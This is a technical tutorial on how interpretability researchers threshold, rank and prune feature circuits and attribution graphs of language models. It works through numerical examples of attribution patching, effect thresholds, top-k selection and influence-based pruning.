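# Thresholding, pruning and aggregating feature circuits across tokens and prompts

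## What a feature circuit is and why it starts out too large to read

A feature circuit is a graph that explains an output of a language model through interpretable parts of the model's internal activity. Most of its nodes represent features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a describable meaning, such as "plural noun" or "say a capital city". Each edge carries an estimate of how strongly one node affects another. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), a paper on software for finding such graphs, lists subject-verb agreement, gender bias and parenthesis matching among the behaviours that researchers have studied this way. The graph for one short prompt can have thousands of nodes and millions of edges. Reducing it to a diagram that a person can follow takes several steps, each of which can lose information.

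A language model takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The layers all add to a running total called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Single neurons are poor nodes for an explanation because most respond to many unrelated concepts.

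### Features, errors and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features plus an error. With a dictionary of *n* features, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split an activation **x** into

$$\mathbf{x} = f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{v}_n + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}$$

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction (the feature), fᵢ is a non-negative number (the feature's activation on this input), **b** is a constant, and **e** is the error, the part that the other terms don't reproduce. Training reduces the error while keeping most fᵢ at zero.

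In a small example with **b** = 0, the activation is (2.9, 1.5) and the SAE has three features, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If the SAE sets the feature activations to 2, 1.5 and 0, the sum is (2.9, 1.2) and the error is (0, 0.3). There are more features than dimensions, and only two of the three are active. Real SAEs have many more features per dimension. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

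They also kept the error in the graph as a separate node. An error node has no describable meaning, but leaving it out would attribute its effects to the features. In an earlier version of the same paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that SAE errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which is not trivial.

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turns input features into output features, which the edges of a circuit need to capture. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a circuit through the MLP can produce an intractably large graph. They instead use a transcoder, a sparse network that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. Each transcoder feature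 has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the output, so a researcher can trace a circuit through the MLP without analyzing its individual neurons.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This already shrinks the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two designs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder per layer, the graph contained a path of length seven in which every feature was about Copenhagen. With a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. The drawback is that the graph may then have a different causal structure from the model. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers in the model, the shorter graph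 does not show this.

### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

An attribution graph is a feature circuit for one prompt, built with transcoders. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and a few likely next tokens. By default, the software from Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. Each feature node represents a feature at one token, so a feature active on five tokens has five nodes.

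To get well-defined edges, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt and then hold two things at the values they took on that run: the attention patterns, meaning the weights that set how much each position draws from each earlier one, and the denominators in the model's normalization steps. They replace each MLP by its transcoder's output plus the error. The outputs still match the original model's exactly on this prompt, and the input to each feature is now a plain sum over earlier nodes. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has weight

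$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the strength of the linear connection. If a feature has edges of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.4 coming from other features and 0.1 from an error node, its total input is 2.0, and the edges say exactly where that came from. Without the freeze, changing a source feature could also change where later positions draw their information from, and no single number would describe the connection.

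Freezing attention patterns leaves out information that later processing can't recover. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier token "Sally". This is correct but explains little, because the graph treats the attention pattern as given and doesn't show how the model came to attend to that token. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

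### Measuring what a node does

An edge in an attribution graph records a direct contribution to the next node. Researchers also want to know what a node does to the final output by all routes together, and for this they need an output measure: a single number computed from the model's predictions. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of contrasting inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure is

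$$m = \log P(\text{“are”}) - \log P(\text{“is”})$$

which rises as the model shifts towards the plural verb. The indirect effect of a node is the change in *m* when a researcher runs the model on "The teacher", sets that one node to the value it has on "The teachers", and lets everything downstream recompute.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so *m* = log(0.1) ≈ −2.3. Replacing the activation of a plural-noun feature changes the probabilities to 0.12 and 0.04, so *m* ≈ −1.1. The feature's indirect effect on this pair is therefore about +1.2.

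An ablation sets a node to some other value to see what the node does. Three values are common. The first is the node's value on the contrasting input, as above. This isolates whatever differs between the inputs, so a feature for "occupation" that is equally active on "teacher" and "teachers" gets an effect of zero, however much it matters to the sentence. The second is zero, which Marks and colleagues use when they have single inputs rather than pairs. The third is the node's average over a dataset. They use averages to test whole circuits, setting every node outside the circuit to its average and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

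The choice of replacement value can decide whether a node appears at all. Suppose the plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", with an average of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to *m*. On "The teacher", replacing the activation with its value from "The teachers" gives an indirect effect of 1.2, and replacing it with the average gives 0.6. Zero-ablation gives 0 because the feature is already at zero. Attribution graphs by default contain only active features, so they also omit features that matter because something suppressed them.

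Computing an indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each node, which is too slow for thousands of nodes. The usual shortcut multiplies the gradient of *m* at the node by the change in the node's activation. This gives estimates for all nodes at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. The values that researchers later compare with a cut-off are therefore estimates that vary in accuracy.

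Edge weights also mean different things in the two families of graph. In the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues, an edge's weight is its estimated effect on the output measure, while in an attribution graph it is a contribution to the input of the next node. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore can't be compared between the two.

### Where the size comes from

Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about a thousand feature nodes. Their smaller model has 17 transcoder layers, and one error node per layer and token adds another 170 nodes. The number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes, because almost any earlier node can feed almost any later one.

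A thousand nodes make a million ordered pairs. Not all of these are possible edges, since a source has to lie in an earlier layer than its target and at the same or an earlier token. If the features are spread evenly over the 17 layers, about a quarter of the pairs qualify. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Active features per token | Tokens | Feature nodes | Possible edges between features |
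|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | about 260,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | about 990,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 24 million |
| 235 | 10 | 2,350 | about 1.4 million |

The last row uses the average that Ameisen and colleagues measured with their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest dictionary for their small research model averaged 88. Doubling the prompt length doubles the nodes and roughly quadruples the edges, which is consistent with their statement that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

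SAE circuits start with even more nodes. Marks and colleagues placed SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M, plus one on the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). The average numbers of active features they list for these 19 SAEs add up to about 1,860 per token. Ten tokens would give more than 18,000 feature nodes, even though the model has only 70 million parameters.

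Large graphs are hard to compute and store, as well as to read. Finding the incoming edges of a node takes a backward pass, and the table of edge weights has a row and a column for every node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) caps its graphs at 100,000 active feature nodes. A full table for that many nodes would have ten billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to an image-generation model and allowed at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which took about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. Even so, its graphs for image features had a median of 10,356 nodes. Because of limits like these, a "raw" graph in a published paper is often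 already incomplete.

With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, standard pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they describe as too much to interpret all at once.

### The operations, and why their order matters

Five operations do most of the work of making these graphs smaller:

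- A researcher can remove every node or edge whose absolute effect falls below a fixed threshold.
- A researcher can rank nodes or edges by influence, roughly the strength of all their paths to the output, and keep the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the total.
- Merging positions turns all appearances of one feature at different tokens into a single node.
- Grouping puts different features with similar roles into one node, a supernode.
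- Combining prompts replaces many single-prompt graphs with one graph for a whole task or dataset.

Pruning and aggregation have no fixed order. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes, then edges, and then group features by hand. Mazur and colleagues merge positions first and then prune the merged graph. Marks and colleagues average effects over many examples before applying a threshold, and when their prompts don't share a template, they sum over positions before averaging. Hanna and colleagues regard combining several circuits into one account of a task as an unsolved problem for attribution graphs.

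Thresholding before summing effects across tokens can produce a graph that has no features in common with the one produced by summing first. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 in absolute value, one feature has an effect of 0.06 at each of three tokens, and another has +0.30 at one token and −0.25 at a different one. Thresholding first removes the first feature and keeps the second at both tokens. Summing first gives totals of 0.18 and 0.05, which keeps the first feature and removes the second.

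## Cutting nodes and edges by the size of their effect

The simplest way to shrink a feature circuit is to delete every node and edge whose estimated effect on the output falls below a fixed number, the effect threshold. Marks and colleagues build their circuits this way:

1. They run the model on a clean input, such as "The teacher", and on a contrasting input, such as "The teachers". They store the activation of every feature and error node, along with the output measure *m*.
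2. They compute the gradient of *m* at every node, meaning the rate at which *m* changes as that node's activation changes. From this they estimate each node's indirect effect.
3. They keep the nodes whose effect, averaged over the dataset, exceeds a node threshold *T*ₙ in absolute value.
4. They estimate the effect of each edge between the remaining nodes.
5. They keep the edges whose absolute effect exceeds an edge threshold *T*ₑ.

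The model has no separate variable for each feature, so we can't compute these gradients directly. Marks and colleagues therefore run the model with each activation vector written as its SAE sum, including the error term. This leaves the predictions unchanged and gives each feature its own gradient.

### Estimating the effect of a node

The shortcut of multiplying the gradient by the change in a node's activation *a* is called attribution patching. It takes the gradient on the clean input:

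$$\widehat{IE}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *a*_patch is the node's value on the contrasting input. The formula treats *m* as a straight line in *a*, so it is exact only when the gradient stays the same all the way from one value to the other. Averaging over *N* = 10 points instead gives the version with integrated gradients:

$$\widehat{IE}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9\}$$

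Suppose a feature has no influence on *m* until its activation passes 1, and then adds 0.3 for every further unit. Moving its activation from 0 to 4 raises *m* by 0.9. The two formulas give:

| Change in activation | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | +0.90 | 0 | +0.96 |
| 4 to 0 | −0.90 | −1.20 | −0.84 |

In the top row, the gradient at the starting point is zero, so attribution patching assigns no effect to a feature that has a large one, and any threshold would delete it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure for edges between larger model components, where the gradient at a single point underestimates the effect if *m* is locally flat. The bottom row shows that attribution patching can also overestimate an effect.

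Marks and colleagues compared estimates from plain attribution patching with exact effects on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", and found that the estimates were too low in the first MLP (layer 0) and the early residual stream. Applying a single threshold to these estimates across the whole model would therefore tend to delete too many early nodes, which mostly detect particular words.

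Estimates can also be too large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the edges between attention heads and MLPs. On a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. Even so, on two of three tasks the estimates recovered previously published circuits better than a slower algorithm that intervenes on edges. Scores can evidently rank edges usefully while getting the sizes of their effects wrong, which is a problem for a fixed threshold because it depends on those sizes.

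The choice of *m* can also make attribution patching fail completely. Some researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unmodified model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching then gives every edge a score of zero, as Syed and colleagues point out.

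Averaging the gradient takes more computation. Marks and colleagues can process nodes together only if none of them depends on another, so the extra computation grows with the number of points and the number of successive stages in the model. Averaging improves whole circuits as well as single scores. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that circuits found with integrated gradients preserve the model's behaviour better than those found with plain attribution patching, even though both methods find mostly the same nodes as exact interventions.

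Scores that are too low do more damage than scores that are too high. A researcher can run an exact intervention on each node that survives the threshold and drop those that don't matter, but nobody checks the nodes that were deleted. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, proposed fixes for both, and gave a method for bounding the probability that misses remain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes computing a reliability score for each attention head and correcting only the doubtful ones, using a second-derivative method that takes more computation.

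A constant factor in the scoring formula can change which nodes and edges pass a fixed threshold. The 2024 version of the paper by Marks and colleagues prints the integrated-gradients formula without the 1/*N*. The formula as printed would make every score ten times as large, so a threshold of 0.1 would be equivalent to 0.01 with the 1/*N* included. The omission is probably a misprint, since both versions of the paper report the same 86-node circuit at a threshold of 0.1.

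### Estimating the effect of an edge

The effect of an edge from an upstream node *u* to a downstream node *d* is the change in *m* when *d* responds to a change in *u* and everything else between them stays at its clean value. Marks and colleagues estimate it as a product of two gradients and a difference:

$$\widehat{IE}_{u \to d} = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

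From right to left, the factors are how much *u* changes, how much *d* changes per unit of *u*, and how much *m* changes per unit of *d*. Both gradients come from the clean input, so averaging improves the node scores but not the edge scores, which keep the weaknesses of attribution patching.

The plain product works when *u* and *d* are directly adjacent, for example when *u* is in the residual stream and *d* is in the MLP that reads from it. Edges from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next need a correction. Information can travel between them directly, but it can also pass through the attention part or the MLP, which have nodes of their own. The gradient of *d* with respect to *u* includes all these routes. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues subtract the routes through each intermediate node *i*:

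$$\widehat{IE}_{u \to d} = \nabla_d m \left( \nabla_u d - \sum_i \nabla_i d \cdot \nabla_u i \right)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, suppose *u* rises by 4, *d* rises by a total of 0.5 per unit of *u*, and *m* rises by 0.2 per unit of *d*. Without the correction, the edge from *u* to *d* gets 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.40. Now suppose an MLP feature between them rises by 0.4 per unit of *u*, and *d* rises by 0.5 per unit of that feature. Then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the total 0.5 passes through the MLP, and the corrected direct edge is 0.2 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.24. If the MLP feature acts only through *d*, the edge from *u* to that feature has an effect of 0.16, so the two edges add up to 0.40. Without the subtraction, they would add up to 0.56 because the MLP route would be counted twice. The final version of the paper gets the same result by treating all intermediate nodes as constants when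 computing the gradient from *u* to *d*.

Gradients also can't predict that a feature will switch on or off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, such as 16, and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept in 74–89% of cases. A newly kept feature jumps from zero to a sizeable activation, but a standard attribution graph predicts no change for it. On one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error of the graph's predictions was 74% of the true change. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores cut this to 12%, but the improved feature values were worse at predicting the model's output on subject-verb agreement. The problem is much smaller for SAEs like those Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia,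 where activations grow continuously from zero. On one such pair, features crossing zero accounted for only about 5% of the squared change.

### An example with five nodes

The following made-up circuit has five nodes, and *m* is again log *P*("are") − log *P*("is"). To keep the arithmetic simple, every relationship is linear, so both formulas give the exact effects.

| Node | Value on "The teacher" | Value on "The teachers" | Gradient of *m* | Effect | Kept at 0.1? |
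|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun (layer 1) | 0 | 4 | 0.15 | +0.60 | yes |
| Occupation (layer 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | no |
| Possible possessive (layer 2) | 0 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.12 | yes |
| Plural verb (layer 4) | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | +0.50 | yes |
| Error node (layer 4) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | +0.08 | no |

The possessive feature has a negative effect because "the teachers" might continue as "the teachers' lounge", which takes "is". The error node is a vector, so its effect is a sum over its components: 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08.

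Three nodes remain, and we now score their edges with an edge threshold of 0.01. Suppose each unit of the plural-noun feature raises the plural-verb feature by 0.4, the possessive feature by 0.2, and *m* directly by 0.074. Suppose also that each unit of the possessive feature lowers the plural-verb feature by 0.03.

| Edge | Calculation | Effect | Kept at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun → plural verb | 0.25 × 0.4 × 4 | +0.400 | yes |
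| Plural noun → possessive | −0.12 × 0.2 × 4 | −0.096 | yes |
| Plural noun → output | 0.074 × 4 | +0.296 | yes |
| Possessive → plural verb | 0.25 × (−0.03) × 1 | −0.0075 | no |

The plural-verb and possessive features also have direct edges to the output, with effects of 0.5 and about −0.11, and both edges are kept. The effects of the three edges leaving the plural-noun feature add up to 0.60, its effect as a node. Because a node's effect is spread over its outgoing edges, single edges tend to have smaller effects than nodes. Researchers therefore set the edge threshold lower, often at a tenth of the node threshold.

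### Negative effects

Without absolute values, the rule would delete the possessive feature in the example, and the circuit would contain only features that push the model towards "are". A model's preference is usually the balance of features that push in opposite directions, and a researcher who keeps only one side can't tell a weak preference from a strong one that other features oppose. In their diagrams, Marks and colleagues colour nodes with positive effects blue and nodes with negative effects, which push the model towards the wrong answer, red.

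In some tasks, positive and negative effects both favour a valid continuation. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and later turn out to have another. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller measured the model's preference between such continuations and kept features with large effects in either direction. The resulting circuit contained subject detectors, which favour "was", and object detectors, which favour the comma. Both kinds were active on the ambiguous sentences, which Hanna and Mueller take as evidence that the model represents both readings at once. They couldn't have tested this if the circuit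 had included only positive effects.

Choosing features by the absolute value of their effect doesn't guarantee that a circuit keeps the balance between the two sides. With the features selected for this sentence type in Pythia-70M, the difference between the two readings was 3.48 times its value in the full model. Hanna and Mueller think this is probably because many important features on the opposing side had effects too small to pass the threshold.

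The sign of an effect also depends on how a paper defines the effect. Marks and colleagues define it as the change in *m* caused by the intervention, so a feature that raises *m* gets a negative score when the intervention sets it to zero. The formula in Hanna and Mueller's paper gives the same feature a positive score with the same absolute value.

### Error nodes

Error nodes must pass the same threshold as features, but each one contains the SAE's whole reconstruction error at one location and token, a vector with 512 components in Pythia-70M. Many small parts of the error can add up to an effect that passes the threshold even if none would pass alone. Large parts can also cancel. If two parts have effects of +0.30 and −0.28, the error node has an effect of 0.02, which is too small to pass.

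A poor SAE moves effects from features to error nodes. If the SAE in the five-node example had no plural-verb feature, the layer 4 error node would absorb that feature's effect, and its own effect would rise from 0.08 to 0.58. It would easily pass the threshold and become the second-strongest node in the graph, but nothing would indicate that it was related to verbs. Marks and colleagues found that error nodes held a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and they suggest that this share could be used to measure SAE quality.

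Some features are nearly as uninformative as error nodes. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model, Marks and colleagues found features that are active mainly on the special token at the start of every text. These features can affect the output enough to pass the threshold, but they are hard to interpret, so Marks and colleagues left them out when labelling the circuit.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

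The effects have the same units as *m*, so rescaling *m* rescales all of them. In the five-node example, the measure used natural logarithms. A researcher could just as well have used base 2, which multiplies every effect by 1.44, or base 10, which multiplies it by 0.43. The model and the features are identical in all three columns:

| Node | Natural log | Base 2 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | +0.60 | +0.87 | +0.26 |
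| Plural verb | +0.50 | +0.72 | +0.22 |
| Possible possessive | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Error node | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Nodes kept at 0.1** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Switching from log-probabilities to probabilities makes a bigger difference. The earlier intervention that moved "is" from 0.20 to 0.12 and "are" from 0.02 to 0.04 had an effect of about 1.2 in log-probability, far above a threshold of 0.1. In probability, the difference between the two words rises from −0.18 to −0.08, a change of exactly 0.1, which does not exceed the threshold. No constant converts one scale to the other, because the same change in log-probability changes the probability of a likely word much more than that of a rare one. The switch can therefore change the order of the nodes as well as the number that survive.

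Different tasks and models raise the same difficulty even when the measure stays fixed. A task on which the model has a strong preference leaves more room for large effects, and a different SAE may divide the same effect among more features. In practice, researchers choose thresholds by hand. Marks and colleagues aimed for a number of nodes that they could label, while still showing the full range of feature types. They used these values:

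| Model | Behaviour | Node threshold | Edge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Agreement across a relative clause or prepositional phrase | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Simple agreement; agreement within a relative clause | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M | Classifying biographies by profession | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Continuing a number sequence | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-70M | Predicting "to" before an infinitive | 0.25 | 0.001 |
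| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement across a relative clause | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The other three kinds of agreement | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The node threshold for Gemma-2-2B varies by a factor of about seven within one family of grammatical tasks. A node with an effect of 0.3 would be well above the threshold for one of the four circuits and below it for the other three. A feature may therefore appear in one published circuit and not in another solely because their thresholds differ.

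Hanna and Mueller used thresholds of 0.1 for nodes and 0.001 for edges on Pythia-70M. This gave 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155, more than twice as many, for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be either what the guitarist knew or the subject of a new clause. For Gemma-2-2B, they raised the node threshold to 0.12 to fit the circuit on a page and keep the number of features to label by hand reasonable. The circuits still had 182 and 179 features. For a separate task, in which Gemma-2-2B answered questions about the sentences, they used a threshold of 0.05.

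The strictness of the 0.1 threshold in these circuits is hard to judge because Hanna and Mueller describe the measure for finding features as a difference in probabilities, but the measure for testing the circuit as a difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). An effect of 0.1 would be ten percentage points on the probability scale, which is large for one feature, while on the logit scale it would change the odds between the two continuations by about 10%.

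### Keeping the top *k* instead

The alternative is to rank the nodes or edges by absolute effect and keep a chosen number from the top. Syed and colleagues do this with edges, keeping the *k* edges with the highest scores. In the five-node example, the top three nodes are the same whether the logarithm is natural, base 2 or base 10. They are also the same if a method overestimates every effect by a factor of two.

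For a single graph, a threshold and a top-*k* rule are interchangeable, since keeping the top *k* is the same as setting a threshold just below the *k*th score. They differ when a researcher applies the same setting to several graphs. A fixed threshold lets the size of the circuit vary with the number of strong effects. If only two nodes matter, it can return two, while a top-50 rule adds 48 weak ones. This advantage depends on effects having a comparable scale across graphs. With a top-*k* rule, the researcher knows in advance how many nodes they will have to label, but learns nothing from the size of the circuit.

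Error nodes matter more under a top-*k* rule than under a fixed threshold, because each error node that ranks in the top *k* pushes out the weakest feature that would otherwise be kept. Under a fixed threshold, keeping an error node doesn't remove anything else.

Measurements by Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, show how much a given *k* can miss. Elimadi trained an SAE on one layer of a version of GPT-2 Small and ranked its active features by absolute effect on two tasks. One task was to name the person who receives something in a sentence, and the other was to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The table gives the number of top-ranked features needed to reach each share of the total absolute effect:

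| Task | Active features | 50% of total | 80% of total | 90% of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Later year | 563 | 14 | 54 | 90 |

Keeping the top 100 features would capture more than 90% of the total on the year task but less than 80% on the recipient task. Keeping the top 10% makes the two shares more similar. The top 10% is 56 features on the year task, which capture just over 80%, and 161 on the recipient task, which capture somewhat less than 80%.

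However, the number of nodes a percentage keeps depends on how many candidates there are. Ten tokens in Pythia-70M give more than 18,000 feature nodes, so the top 1% is about 180. Adding ten irrelevant words to the prompt would roughly double that number, even if the model's reasons for its prediction stayed the same. Percentages can also hide how many features a reader has to inspect. Elimadi compared this model with one trained to resist small disturbances of its input. The resistant model needed 23.1% of its active features to reach 90% on the recipient task, and the ordinary model needed 21.3%. But the resistant model had fewer active features in total, so its share came to 276 features, compared with 343 for the ordinary model.

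## Pruning by share of influence on the output

Ameisen and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds, which depend on the units of the effects, by ranking nodes and edges by their share of the total influence on the output. Their algorithm works on the attribution graph of one prompt:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then scale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to 1.
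2. Add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output. This sum is the node's influence.
3. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they hold 80% of the total.
4. Score each edge between the remaining nodes by its scaled weight times the influence of the node it points to. Keep the top edges until they hold 98% of the total score.

### Computing influence

A made-up graph has one input token *e*, three features *a*, *b* and *c*, and one output. The token is the only input to *a* and *b*. Feature *c* receives 3 from *a* and 1 from *b*. The output receives 4 from *c* and −1 from *b*, so *b* supports *c* but also suppresses the output directly.

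Scaling divides the absolute weight of each edge by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same target:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

Here *A* with an arrow is the edge weight from before, and *A* with a comma is an entry in the matrix of scaled weights, which has a row for each target and a column for each source.

| Edge | Weight | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|
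| *e* → *a* | only input | 1 |
| *e* → *b* | only input | 1 |
| *a* → *c* | 3 | 0.75 |
| *b* → *c* | 1 | 0.25 |
| *c* → output | 4 | 0.8 |
| *b* → output | −1 | 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of its scaled weights. The path from *a* through *c* to the output has strength 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Multiplying the matrix *A* by itself computes these products for all paths of two steps at once, *A*³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

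$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The closed form follows because multiplying (*I* − *A*) by (*I* + *A* + *A*² + …) cancels every term except *I*. The series always ends, since the graph has no loops and therefore has a longest path. In the example, that path has three steps:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
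| *e* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *c* | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *a* | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge chosen with probability equal to the edge's scaled weight, and it ends at a node with no incoming edges. Every walk in the example ends at *e*, so *e* has an influence of 1. In a real graph, walks end at input tokens or error nodes.

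When a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues weight each one by its probability. If a feature has influence 0.5 on a token with probability 0.7 and influence 0.1 on a token with probability 0.2, its combined influence is 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37.

A reimplementation that follows the published pseudocode literally will give the wrong result, because the pseudocode multiplies *B* by the output probabilities without transposing *B* first. This measures how strongly the outputs influence each node, which is zero everywhere. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly.

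### Where the 80% cut falls

The influences in the example add up to 2.8, which gives these cumulative shares:

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share | Pseudocode at 80% | Smallest set reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 1.0 | 36% | keep | keep |
| *c* | 0.8 | 64% | keep | keep |
| *a* | 0.6 | 86% | drop | keep |
| *b* | 0.4 | 100% | drop | drop |

The pseudocode keeps a node if the cumulative share up to and including that node is at most the threshold. It therefore stops at 64% and drops both *a* and *b*. Feature *c* loses both its inputs, and no path from the token to the output remains.

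*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a slightly different rule, as do Mazur and colleagues: keep the fewest top nodes whose influence adds up to the threshold. This rule keeps *a*, so the chain from *e* through *a* and *c* to the output survives. It drops *b*, which has the only inhibiting edge in the graph, so a reader of the pruned graph couldn't tell that anything had opposed the output.

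Barring ties, the two rules differ by at most one node, which rarely matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The pseudocode's condition for nodes may be a slip, because its edge step includes the edge that crosses the threshold. The documentation for the software from Hanna and colleagues also describes the rule loosely, as keeping nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. With nodes ranked from strongest to weakest, a literal reading would keep *a* and *b* and delete the two most influential nodes.

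Output nodes have to be exempt from the ranking. They have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero and any cut below 100% would remove them. The edge step in the pseudocode also requires them, since it sets each one's score to its probability.

Neither the paper by Hanna and colleagues nor the package documentation states whether the software always keeps input tokens. Mazur and colleagues rank input nodes together with features. Including tokens in the ranking can change which features are kept, because tokens often have high influence and take up part of the 80%. If we leave *e* out of the ranking in the example, the total falls to 1.8 and the cumulative shares become 44% for *c*, 78% for *a* and 100% for *b*. The smallest set reaching 80% now includes *b*, and the pseudocode's rule keeps *a*.

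A token can also matter to the model but have little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their graph, "National" had minimal influence on the output. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show. Pruning could remove such a word from the graph if tokens are not exempt.

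### Pruning the edges

After the node step, the algorithm scales the incoming edges again, using only the nodes that remain, and recomputes influence. The score of an edge from *s* to *t* is

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

with an output node's probability standing in for its influence. In terms of the backward walk, this is the probability that the walk uses that edge. A weak edge into an important node can outrank a strong edge into an unimportant one.

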